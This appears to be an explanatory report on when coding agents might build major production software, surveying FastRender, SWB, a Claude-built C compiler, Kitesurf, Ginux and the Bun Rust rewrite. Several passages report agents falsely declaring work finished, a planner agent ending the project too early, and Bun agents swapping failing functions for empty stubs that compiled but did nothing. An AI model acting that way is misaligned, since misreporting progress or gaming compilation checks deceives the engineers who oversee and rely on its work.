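# When AI agents might build major production software, and what would make such a project happen

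## What would count as major production software built by agents?

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to write, run and test code with little step-by-step prompting. A person or another agent gives it a task, such as adding a feature. The model reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. For large projects, engineers place one or more agents inside a harness, which is software that gives them tasks, tools, tests and a shared code repository. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a harness at OpenAI that lets Codex start the product, take screenshots of it, search its logs and send code changes to other agents for review. Single runs there regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

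Production software is software that real users depend on and that someone maintains, secures and takes responsibility for. Much of what agents make does not meet this standard. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that a prototype that appears to work may still be insecure, hard to maintain or poorly tested, and that these problems matter most in large enterprises and regulated sectors.

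By late 2026 agents had written compilers, browser engines and million-line rewrites of existing programs in days or weeks. It is still unclear when they will do most of the work on a large new system that people rely on, and the answer depends heavily on how those terms are defined. Under a loose definition, this happened in January 2026.

### A forecast and its two revisions

On 8 January 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI-assisted coding, predicted that somebody would build a full web browser "mostly using AI assistance" within three years. He added that this would not be surprising (Willison, 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). He was answering sceptics who say that language models can manage toy projects but nothing large or serious.

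Willison picked a browser partly because it is among the most complicated software projects he could imagine. An agent building a browser can also check its own work. Standards bodies publish rules for how browsers must handle the languages of the web, and browser makers share conformance suites, which are sets of tests for whether a program follows those rules. The main suite, Web Platform Tests, contains about 2.25 million individual checks. An agent can run the tests and count how many pass, so it does not need a person to judge each change. Willison called the suites "the cheat code", though he noted that a browser must also handle real websites, which vary in ways the standards don't cover.

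A browser is a slightly odd test case because it is both unusually large and unusually well specified. If agents built one, that would be weaker evidence that they could build, say, a hospital records system, for which nobody has written down two million expected results to check it against.

Eleven days later, Willison (2026) conceded in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he "may have been off by three years". Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had published FastRender, a browser of over a million lines that its agents wrote in about a week. FastRender was roughly the quality he had in mind, although he didn't expect any such project to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. On 27 January, Willison (2026) responded in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* to a 20,000-line browser that one engineer had made with one agent in three days. He raised his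 forecast to a "production-grade" browser, built by a small team using AI assistance, by 2029.

The revision raised the standard for quality but, perhaps unintentionally, loosened the requirement for AI authorship. The first version required AI to do most of the work, while the last requires only that a small team use AI assistance, so a team that wrote half the code by hand would qualify. A forecast of when agents will build such software needs the original requirement that AI do most of the work.

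### Four scales

A project can be major, agent-built and in production to different degrees, and it may rate high on one of these and low on another. It helps to give separate scores for its size, the share of its code that agents wrote, its novelty and how much people depend on it.

The best measure of size is human effort. A major system would take an unaided human team several years to build, which typically means hundreds of thousands of lines of code or more. Line counts alone are a poor guide now that agents can write code with so little effort. The 20,000-line browser and the million-line one could both display ordinary pages. The count also depends on whether tests are included. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes SWB, a browser that Claude wrote for Rašić over seven weeks, which has about 400,000 lines of browser code and another 500,000 lines of tests.

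On the second scale, agent-built means that agents wrote nearly all the code, regardless of who set the goals and reviewed the result. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI applied the strictest version of this standard. Codex wrote the product, tests, documentation and internal tools, and the engineers wrote no code. Few teams will have such a clear record of who wrote what. Andreas Kling leads Ladybird, a non-profit project to build a new browser, whose maintainers use AI tools every day. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, argued that what matters is who is responsible for the code, not whether someone typed it by hand. That is a sensible rule for running a project, but it gives the project little reason to track the share of code written by agents, which forecasters need.

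A new system differs from a port, which rewrites an existing program in another language and keeps its behaviour. Agents writing a port can check their work against the old program. Ladybird's developers used Claude Code and Codex to port parts of their JavaScript engine to the Rust language, producing 25,000 lines in two weeks. The much larger agent-written rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is also a port. Some projects fall between a port and a new system because they reuse existing components. The infrastructure company Cloudflare used agents to build Kitesurf, a browser engine for AI agents rather than people. It takes parts from Blitz, an existing rendering engine, and from Stylo, the component that handles page styling in Firefox (Martinho, Constant and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Kitesurf*). Rašić forbade such reuse in SWB.

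People can use software without depending on it. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird's first alpha release*, found that most sites he tried worked in the November 2026 version of the browser. He planned to keep it for anonymous browsing but declined to sign in to GitHub, Gmail or any other sensitive account with it. Rašić likewise opens stray links in SWB, which stores nothing on disk. Neither man would lose much if these browsers disappeared.

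| Project | Size | Agent-written share | Novelty | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | About a million lines | All of it | New | Hundreds of internal users, some outside testers |
| SWB | About 400,000 lines, plus tests | All of it | New | Its owner, for reading websites |
| Kitesurf | An engine with limited web coverage | Agents built features; people handled architecture and review | New, with reused parts | Users of a free beta |
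| Ladybird | A full engine, four years to alpha | Human code at first, heavy agent use in 2026 | New | Early adopters |

Every project in the table is weak on dependence. OpenAI's product comes closest, since some employees used it daily, but a few hundred colleagues of the people who built it are forgiving users. Cloudflare's *Kitesurf is now open source* (2026) still described Kitesurf in November as "experimental and under heavy development".

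### Three conditions, and two ways to use them

The forecasting question concerns a planned commercial project that a team leads, which adds three conditions to the four scales. The first is expert oversight, which means that people who know the field decide the design, judge the results and correct the process. The second is a development horizon of at least a year, measured in calendar time from the start of the project to its dependable release. The third is a commercial target, which is a stated aim to sell the product or run a business on it.

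As part of a definition, these conditions exclude demonstrations. SWB does not count, however good it becomes, because Rašić set out to see how an autonomous AI system behaves on a large project. As causal claims, they mean that agents will not produce a large system that people depend on without experts, a long run-up and a commercial purpose. Suppose an amateur with one agent gives away a browser in 2027 and ten million people come to rely on it. That would refute the causal claim, but by the definition the event would not have happened. A forecaster who switches between the two uses can never be proved wrong, because they can dismiss every counterexample as a project that does not count.

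Adding a condition to the definition, such as a commercial aim, can only lower the probability of the event, because commercially aimed browsers are a subset of all browsers. But if a condition helps cause success, projects that meet it are more likely to succeed.

There is already some thin evidence on the causal claims. Rašić gave no technical input, does not read Rust and never looked at the code, yet within two months he had a browser good enough for reading websites. Building a browser of that quality evidently doesn't require experts, though building one that holds passwords might. Even Rašić had to step in as a manager. In the first days parallel agents kept editing the same files, and the project recovered only after he limited it to one agent working on one thing at a time. Ladybird provides evidence on the commercial condition. It is funded by donations and sponsorships and lists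 "No monetization" among its distinguishing features, yet it employs a full-time team and has built an engine that competes with Safari's on standards tests. Sponsors can apparently replace customers as a source of funding, at least up to an alpha release.

### What "a year" measures

The one-year condition could mean twelve calendar months or the amount of work that would take people a year. For most of the history of software, the two were close enough that nobody had to choose between them.

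A project can now fail a one-year test by calendar time but pass it by the time the work would have taken without agents. Lopopolo estimated that his team built its product in about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The work took five months, so the same team would have needed about fifty months, or a little over four years, by hand. The tenfold figure is a guess from a company that sells the tool, but even a threefold speed-up would imply fifteen months by hand, which is still more than a year.

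Both readings of the condition would make a poor rule. The effort reading adds almost nothing for a browser engine, because any system of major scale already meets it. The calendar reading penalises speed. *Ladybird, the browser built from scratch, hits alpha* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that Ladybird took four years of development to reach alpha. If better agents let a company ship an equally ambitious and fully dependable browser in eight months, a strict calendar rule would exclude it. It seems better to include human effort in the measure of size and treat the calendar year as a prediction about how long such projects will take. Calendar time should count after release, because a record of dependable service still takes as long to build as it did before.

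### Resolution criteria for a browser engine

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Some of the thresholds for Willison's example already exist. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* sets out what a browser maker must do before its own engine may run on iPhones there. The engine must pass 80% of Test262, the test suite for the JavaScript language, and 90% of Web Platform Tests, where the total is the highest number of subtests that any browser on the suite's public results page runs. The maker must publish a policy for receiving security reports and a list of the flaws it has fixed, and should resolve most flaws within 30 days. These thresholds have the advantage that Apple chose them for its own purposes, not to make an AI forecast come true.

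A question could then resolve Yes if, by its closing date, one browser meets all of the following:

1. Its makers wrote their own layout and JavaScript engines and did not fork Chromium, WebKit or Firefox's Gecko. They may use general libraries for fonts, graphics and video.
2. It passes 90% of Web Platform Tests and 80% of Test262, counted as Apple counts them.
3. At least one million people a month use a stable release, neither alpha nor beta, for six months running.
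4. Throughout those six months its makers meet Apple's rules on disclosing and fixing security flaws.
5. Coding agents wrote at least 90% of the lines in the engine, leaving out tests.
6. A company sells the browser or runs a business on it, and experienced browser engineers direct the work.

The figures of a million users and 90 per cent agent-written lines are judgement calls. A million users is a small fraction of Chrome's user base, but far too many for all of them to be programmers trying the software out of curiosity. Ninety per cent is one way to define "nearly all".

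The test threshold is the least useful criterion. Ladybird (2026) reported 2,184,722 passes at the end of October, about 97% of the suite, so the browser cleared Apple's 90% bar for Web Platform Tests before releasing an alpha. About 60,000 of those passes came in five days, after the developers pointed coding agents at the suite and told them to fill in what was missing. Raising the threshold to 98% would hardly help, because it would exclude Firefox, which passed 2,189,315 tests. Martinho and colleagues add that the tests measure conformance to standards, not whether a browser can handle real websites. The threshold could also exclude Kitesurf even if a business had relied on it for years. In August Kitesurf passed about 215,000 tests, under a tenth of the suite if Cloudflare counted in the same units, but its makers argue that AI agents can tolerate imperfect page rendering.

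The rule on users counts people, but Kitesurf's users are mostly programs. If the rule counted browsing sessions instead, Cloudflare might satisfy it without any human readers.

The other rules affect Ladybird more than any other case. It currently fails on users and on security, and Kling (2026) makes "no promises" about security in *Ladybird is now in alpha*. Even if it fixed both by 2029, the commercial rule would exclude it for as long as it remained a non-profit without revenue from users. Without that rule, it would then be a leading candidate, depending on how one counts the agents' share. The engine contains years of human-written code, so 90% of *all* lines may be out of reach for a long time, though 90% of the lines added in the past year might not be. Neither the commercial rule nor the agents' share would be an obstacle under Willison's own wording, which requires only a small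 team and AI assistance.

The last requirement is the deadline, which can be read two ways. Willison first spoke of three years from January 2026, which points to January 2029, but "by 2029" can also mean by the end of that year. From early December 2026, the first reading leaves about 25 months and the second about 37. The difference matters more after subtracting the time needed to meet the other requirements. A project that needs a year to reach a stable release and then six months of steady use would have to start by July 2027 (about seven months away) on the early reading, or by the end of June 2028 (nearly nineteen months away) on the late one.

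## What have agents built from scratch, and what kept it out of production?

In early 2026, engineers published three experiments in which agents built large programs from scratch. Two of the programs were browsers, and the third was a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. All three worked to some degree, but none became a product. A team that starts on a production browser in 2027 or 2028 can learn from these experiments.

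### FastRender and the problem of coordination

FastRender began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to plan a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model lost track of what it was doing and often stopped and reported success when it was far from finished. But it wrote good code in small pieces, so Lin tried to divide the job among many agents.

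Lin's first harness for multiple agents gave them all equal status. They shared a file that showed who was working on what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held their locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, according to Lin's original announcement. Lin then removed the locks and let any agent read the file at any time, but the harness rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard parts of the engine.

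Lin's next design gave agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. In one of several revisions, each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, Lin combined planning and supervision in a single agent, which paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. He concluded that he had given it too many duties at once. He also removed the judge, because the other agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

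The final design is a tree of planners. The planner at the top is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide its part the same way. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends its planner a note on what it changed and any problems it found. Workers do not communicate with each other. Lin originally included an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers were soon waiting for it, so he removed it too.

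This system ran for about a week without intervention. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said it peaked at about 2,000 agents, with around 300 on each machine. People could stop the agents during a run but not redirect them. The agents made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour and wrote over a million lines. To help them check their work, Lin stored the official web standards alongside the code and had the agents compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. The agents wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code before it can run.

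By late January FastRender could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, but without JavaScript, which most interactive features on the web depend on. One agent had disabled it because the browser's own JavaScript engine was unfinished. Another had brought in QuickJS, an existing engine, so that it could continue its own work in the meantime. The agents also copied and modified Taffy, a library that handles two common methods of page layout. Lin had told them to build the browser from scratch but had not said which libraries they could use. In a later run he listed the forbidden ones, which solved the problem.

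The instructions caused other trouble. When Lin asked the agents to implement the standards, they spent time on features that few websites use. They paid little attention to speed until he demanded it and enforced time limits. They also built an early version of the browser, without JavaScript, on a structure that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin attributed this to his own specification, although an experienced browser engineer might have noticed the problem without being told.

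### The dispute over FastRender

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes, tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had published no version known to work and no demonstration that others could reproduce. embedding-shapes did not expect a rival to Chrome, but argued that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had written, fairly modestly, that the browser "kind of works".

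Lin told Willison in their interview that he had tolerated errors on purpose. When he required every commit to be correct, a single typing mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Other agents usually fixed small errors within a few commits when he allowed them, and the error rate stayed steady. Lin later added that a release would need a final round of repairs. He said of the browser in the interview, "We never intended for it to be a production software".

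The trade-off seems reasonable for an experiment in coordination, but it does not excuse announcing a browser without a single version that others could build. embedding-shapes was right about the evidence Cursor had provided. But by 19 January, three days after the criticism appeared, Willison was running FastRender and taking screenshots, which refuted the stronger charge that the agents had produced nothing that worked.

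### One engineer, one agent and 20,000 lines

embedding-shapes then set out to build a browser with a single Codex agent. The rules, as embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, listed them, allowed three days and no third-party Rust packages. The browser had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS, and it could use libraries that commonly come with those systems. Roughly 14,000 of the 20,000 lines were the engine and its Linux support, and the other 6,000 were for Windows and macOS.

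*browser-challenge*, a collection of Willison's posts on the subject (2026), reports that the browser displayed his blog correctly except for one missing image, and that he found the code fairly readable. He had expected such a project to need an elaborate harness and millions of lines of code. In an online discussion, Willison said FastRender had seemed to be the first real example of thousands of agents achieving something that could not be done another way, until the smaller browser undermined that impression.

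By then FastRender had about 1.6 million lines, eighty times as many. It may well have supported more of the web's features, but nobody seems to have run both browsers through the same tests. The line count may reflect how many agents were running, or how often they duplicated each other's work, as much as what the program can do.

Lin could not intervene during a run, while embedding-shapes directed the agent throughout. The smaller browser is therefore good evidence that a swarm isn't necessary, but it does not show that one agent could have done the same job without human direction.

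### A C compiler and the tests behind it

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked sixteen copies of Claude to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Carlini's harness was much simpler than Lin's. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a short script that started Claude with standing instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track its progress and work out what to do next. When a session ended, the script started another, and it would continue until someone stopped it. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared one. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to the shared copy. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose another.

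Carlini's project had no planner or judge, and its locks worked well enough, although locks had failed in Lin's project. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, while Lin's all had to lock the same file. Carlini's agents could also easily find separate work, because for most of the project each could pick a different failing test.

Carlini put most of his effort into these tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent works towards whatever its tests measure, so a flawed test leads it to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change. He made the tests print only a few lines, since long printouts fill up the limited amount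 of text a model can consider at once. He also included a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude cannot tell how much time has passed and would otherwise run tests for hours.

The method broke down when the agents reached the Linux kernel, a single large job with no separate tests to share out. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini got around this by having his harness compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established free compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, at least one of the files Claude's compiler had compiled was probably at fault, and the harness could narrow down which. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

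This solution required a finished compiler to compare with. Agents building a new type of software would have no such reference.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. Claude had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. The resulting compiler, about 100,000 lines long, could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It could also compile large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

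Even so, Carlini said it could not replace a real compiler. It could not build some programs. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's versions for his demonstration. The programs it compiled were also slow. Even with all optimisations on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off, which tests of correctness would not reveal.

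The clearest failure was in booting ordinary PCs, which start in an old 16-bit mode. Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code for that stage, and Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it handed this part to GCC. Carlini wrote that he "tried (hard!)" to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and repairs often broke things that already worked. He thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model he was using, Claude Opus 4.6. Those limits had been rising quickly. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program.

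### What followed by the end of 2026

Kitesurf had a commercial purpose from the start, because Cloudflare already sold a service that runs browsers for automated programs. Martinho and colleagues explain that Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, uses too much memory for every AI agent to have its own copy. Work began in May. An AI agent first tried to adapt an existing engine to Cloudflare's platform, but the results were poor until staff gave it a solid plan and a clear definition of success.

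The team then chose which groups of Web Platform Tests the agents should work on and in what order. The team also had Kitesurf and Chromium carry out the same tasks on real websites and compared the pages at every step. As with Carlini's compiler, the agents needed an established product to measure their work against.

In the August tests, Kitesurf used about a fifth as much memory as Chromium to take screenshots, but took 1.8 times as long. It could not play video or keep a user logged in through a long session. Cloudflare has since reported more than 235,000 passes on Web Platform Tests, which is modestly more than in August but still around a tenth of the suite.

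SWB's owner, Rašić, ignored the conformance suites and gave Claude a list of websites that had to work, such as the BBC and Wikipedia. Claude wrote small tests, ran them in Chromium and copied the behaviour it observed. On the BBC's page, SWB placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium put them. SWB still handles complex web applications poorly, because they use a huge number of browser functions that Claude has not finished writing.

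SWB had 400,000 lines of code, four times as many as Carlini's compiler, yet Rašić had seen no maintenance problems. Its main model was the newer Opus 5.5, so models may have improved at managing large programs. SWB's large test suite and the rule of one feature at a time may also have helped. But Rašić does not read the code, so he would notice only problems that show up when he uses the browser.

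Gregory Kurtzer, one of the founders of the CentOS version of Linux, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, to write an operating system kernel called Ginux. His *Ginux* reports that one continuous agent task wrote it in eleven days. The kernel is not a copy of Linux, but it can run some existing Linux programs without changes and start most of Rocky Linux 10, a complete operating system. Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 139,000 lines and cost about $8,000.

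A kernel is harder to check than a compiler. Kurtzer's main test was whether Ginux could start systemd, the program that launches and supervises the other services on many Linux systems. Systemd relies on so many parts of the kernel that running it exposes many faults. The agent wrote code, ran it on a simulated computer, studied the failure and tried again. Kurtzer decided the architecture, interpreted difficult failures and judged when each stage was complete. He closed his code editor so he would not be tempted to fix anything by hand. According to Huxiu, he found that many faults produced believable output while breaking the rules that Linux programs rely on.

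Ginux came within about 20% of Linux in simple speed tests, but Kurtzer calls it a research prototype. It supports little hardware and has had no independent security audit, and he doesn't claim it is ready for production.

These projects also suggest that the code itself has become cheap, since each cost less than employing a software engineer for a year. Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents a line and Ginux about six. Rašić used spare capacity on a $100-a-month subscription, but he estimated that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at standard rates, or about two cents for each line of the browser. These per-line costs are only roughly comparable, because compiler code and browser code take different amounts of work per line.

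Cursor reported that one of its long-running agents added secure password prompting to the company's existing command-line tool, which people already maintained. The tool now uses the feature. The browsers, compiler and kernel that agents built from scratch do not appear to have reached production by early December 2026. Kitesurf is the closest, with a free public beta.

### Missing capability and missing intent

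A system may stay out of production because agents could not make it good enough, or because nobody was trying to make it a product. One way to tell which is to check whether anyone tried and failed to fix a particular defect.

| Defect | What its makers did about it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler: oversized start-up code, slow output | Carlini tried to fix several such limits without full success | Missing capability, as of Opus 4.6 |
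| FastRender: failed builds | Lin accepted errors to keep the agents working quickly | Missing intent |
| FastRender: borrowed libraries | Lin gave clearer instructions, which worked | Missing intent |
| FastRender: JavaScript switched off | Agents were still writing the engine | Unclear |
| SWB: trouble with complex web applications | Claude is still adding functions | Unclear |
| Kitesurf: no video or long logged-in sessions in August | Cloudflare is still developing it | Unclear |
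| Ginux: little hardware support, no security audit | Kurtzer made no claim to production readiness | Mostly missing intent |

Only the compiler provides clear evidence that agents lacked the necessary ability, and the model that built it was already old when Rašić began SWB. FastRender and Ginux are weaker evidence of what agents cannot do, because both were research projects. Even an excellent human team would probably not produce a dependable browser or kernel in a few weeks of research.

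Lack of intent may not be the only thing that kept these projects out of production. Most of them never faced the demands of production, such as hostile websites, unusual hardware or years of updates, so nobody knows how well the agents would have coped. Kitesurf is a better test, since Cloudflare has experienced engineers, a business reason to finish and customers who could use the result. It was still experimental six months after the first commit. That could mean that the remaining work is hard for agents, or only that six months is a short time to build a browser engine.

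Graham Dumpleton's work suggests that an expert's own standards can also delay a release. He created mod_wsgi, a long-established tool for running Python websites, and has been building a new project, Muru, with AI doing much of the work. In November, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that "deciding what isn't good enough yet is still down to me". Dumpleton intends to keep polishing Muru until he would trust it.

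Kurtzer describes a third kind of obstacle. Linux is valuable partly because hardware makers, software companies and volunteers have supported it for decades, and because programs that run on it are likely to keep running. Ginux has no comparable community, and its users cannot count on the same compatibility. A better model could write more hardware support, and a company could decide to sell the result, but other organisations would still have to test it and choose to rely on it.

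## Which agent-written systems are already in use?

By late 2026, people were using at least three systems written mostly or entirely by agents. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and agents translated most of it into a different programming language in May. OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT through software that Codex wrote, and its staff use the million-line product that Lopopolo's team built. Anthropic owns Bun, so each system's owner also sells the agents that wrote it. Most of the figures on these systems come from employees of the two companies, although outsiders can test Bun.

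### Why Bun's creator wanted a rewrite

Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for release. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Claude Code runs on Bun, and hosting companies such as Vercel support it, so a fault in Bun can break many other programs.

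Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, without AI, in Zig. Zig programmers must state in the code when to release each piece of memory, while JavaScript releases memory automatically. Bun has to combine the two approaches, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The team checked every change with a tool that detects memory errors and tested Bun on random programs around the clock, but they kept finding bugs. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler catches many of these mistakes.

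Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it, and that they could not fix bugs or add features in the meantime. He said the team would never have done it. Instead he set aside a week to see whether the new model could rewrite the code, and at first he didn't expect it to work.

### Eleven days in May

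Before any agent wrote code, Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. He also decided to keep the Rust version as close to the Zig version as possible, so that his team would recognise it, and to wait until after the release to make it better Rust.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide, which Gergely put at about 600 lines in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter. Porting to Rust also required working out how long each piece of data stays in use, which the Zig code often left unstated. Agents traced every field of every data structure and proposed an answer for each, two more agents criticised each proposal, and Claude saved the results in a second guide. Sumner read both guides.

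The first trial covered three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. Sumner separated the jobs because agents, like people, tend to favor accepting code they have written. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

The reviewers later found mistakes that the compiler did not detect. In one case, Claude's code set another library to close a data channel a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again.

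The full run went wrong within two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code disrupted one another's work with version-control commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Sumner lacked the disk space to give every agent its own copy, so he banned the commands and split 64 agents evenly across four copies. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute and two reviewers examined every change, but none of the code worked yet.

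Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but parts of the old program depended on each other in circles. Removing these circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The harness grouped the errors by package and shared them among the 64 agents, who cleared them in about twelve hours by Gergely's count, mostly overnight. At first, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, and wrote long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

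The agents then got Bun to print its version number, run a single test file and finally run its whole test suite. The suite makes more than a million checks, and about 1.39 million on one version of Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could be used on both versions of Bun and, as Willison (2026) pointed out, serve as a conformance suite. Some tests deliberately use up network connections or fill the disk, and these crashed the machine several times.

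On Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. Sumner himself checked that the tests were really running, then merged the code.

Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output, looking for mistakes and changing the agents' instructions. When something went wrong, he corrected the process that produced the code and had the agents fix the code. The change added more than a million lines, too many for one person to read closely in that time, but he compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences.

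At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000. Sumner's estimate of a year for three engineers is a guess by someone whose employer sells the model, but it isn't obviously too high. Gergely warns that rewrites by hand usually overrun because the old program keeps gaining features that engineers must copy, and that one planned for nine months can easily take eighteen.

### What a million checks missed

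By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" function always runs the code inside it, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose drops that code from release builds. One of these assertions contained a step that Bun needed for reloading web pages during development, so reloading worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds.

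Another regression came from a temporary value left in the code. Claude had entered 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, and commented that a later stage would supply the proper number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Evidently no test used enough files to reveal the error.

After merging the port, the team ran eleven rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. They also began feeding random inputs to every part of Bun that reads code or data files. When an input causes a crash, Claude writes a fix and a person reviews it. This had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July.

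### From merged code to a stable release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that the team had not yet released.

Prisma, which makes database tools, also put the preview into production. Its hosting service pauses idle programs and later resumes them. With the old Bun, database queries could hang forever after a pause, because Bun still counted dead connections as live. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly.

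The stable release took longer, coming out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge. Sumner had first announced it for 7 July, then missed that date and several others. The port may not have caused all of the delay, since version 1.4 also added many features, including image processing and browser automation.

Bun (2026) reported that version 1.4 fixed over 2,900 issues, more than halved the processor time that Claude Code typically uses, and passed 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the older runtime that Bun aims to replace. Rust accounts for only part of these improvements, because the figures cover all the work since version 1.3.0 and some of the savings came from a change in how Bun allocates memory.

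A memory leak that Sumner measured is better evidence of what Rust contributed. Building the same small project 2,000 times in one process took 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old Zig version and 0.6 in the new Rust version. Bun's engineers had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the fix, partly because Zig has no automatic clean-up and they could not be confident that the fix was right.

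Some long-standing users were unhappy. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, published just before the release, Piirainen listed the missed dates and noted that Bun had over 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision, compared with 441 for the web library React. An automated account called robobun had made 15,800 commits in the previous month, twenty times as many as Sumner. Piirainen also argued that the port had not delivered the promised memory safety, because it contained so many "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust's compiler relaxes some of its checks.

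The missed dates and the backlog are fair criticisms, and the backlog suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them. The argument about safety is weaker, because the compiler now checks most of a program that previously had no such protection. Sumner put about 4% of the Rust code inside unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. One bad line there can still corrupt memory elsewhere, so the risk may be larger than 4% suggests. Piirainen would have preferred more disciplined Zig. Sumner had planned that approach before his experiment succeeded, though he expected the result to be awkward to use and to offer none of Rust's guarantees.

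The new version has needed regular repairs since August. Bun reported that version 1.4.2 fixed two regressions from 1.4.1, one of which stopped programs that used the web framework Elysia from loading. It also fixed some rare crashes and a case in which Bun closed the same file twice. Sumner (2026) reported in *Bun v1.4.3* that the October release fixed another 166 issues and added a type checker, which looks for certain mistakes in TypeScript code. The type checker is itself a port, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. TypeScript.fm's *Prettier in Bun, Deno's Spiritual Successor, and Extraction Models Are A Thing* (2026) reported that version 1.4.4, released later that month, added a port of the code formatter Prettier.

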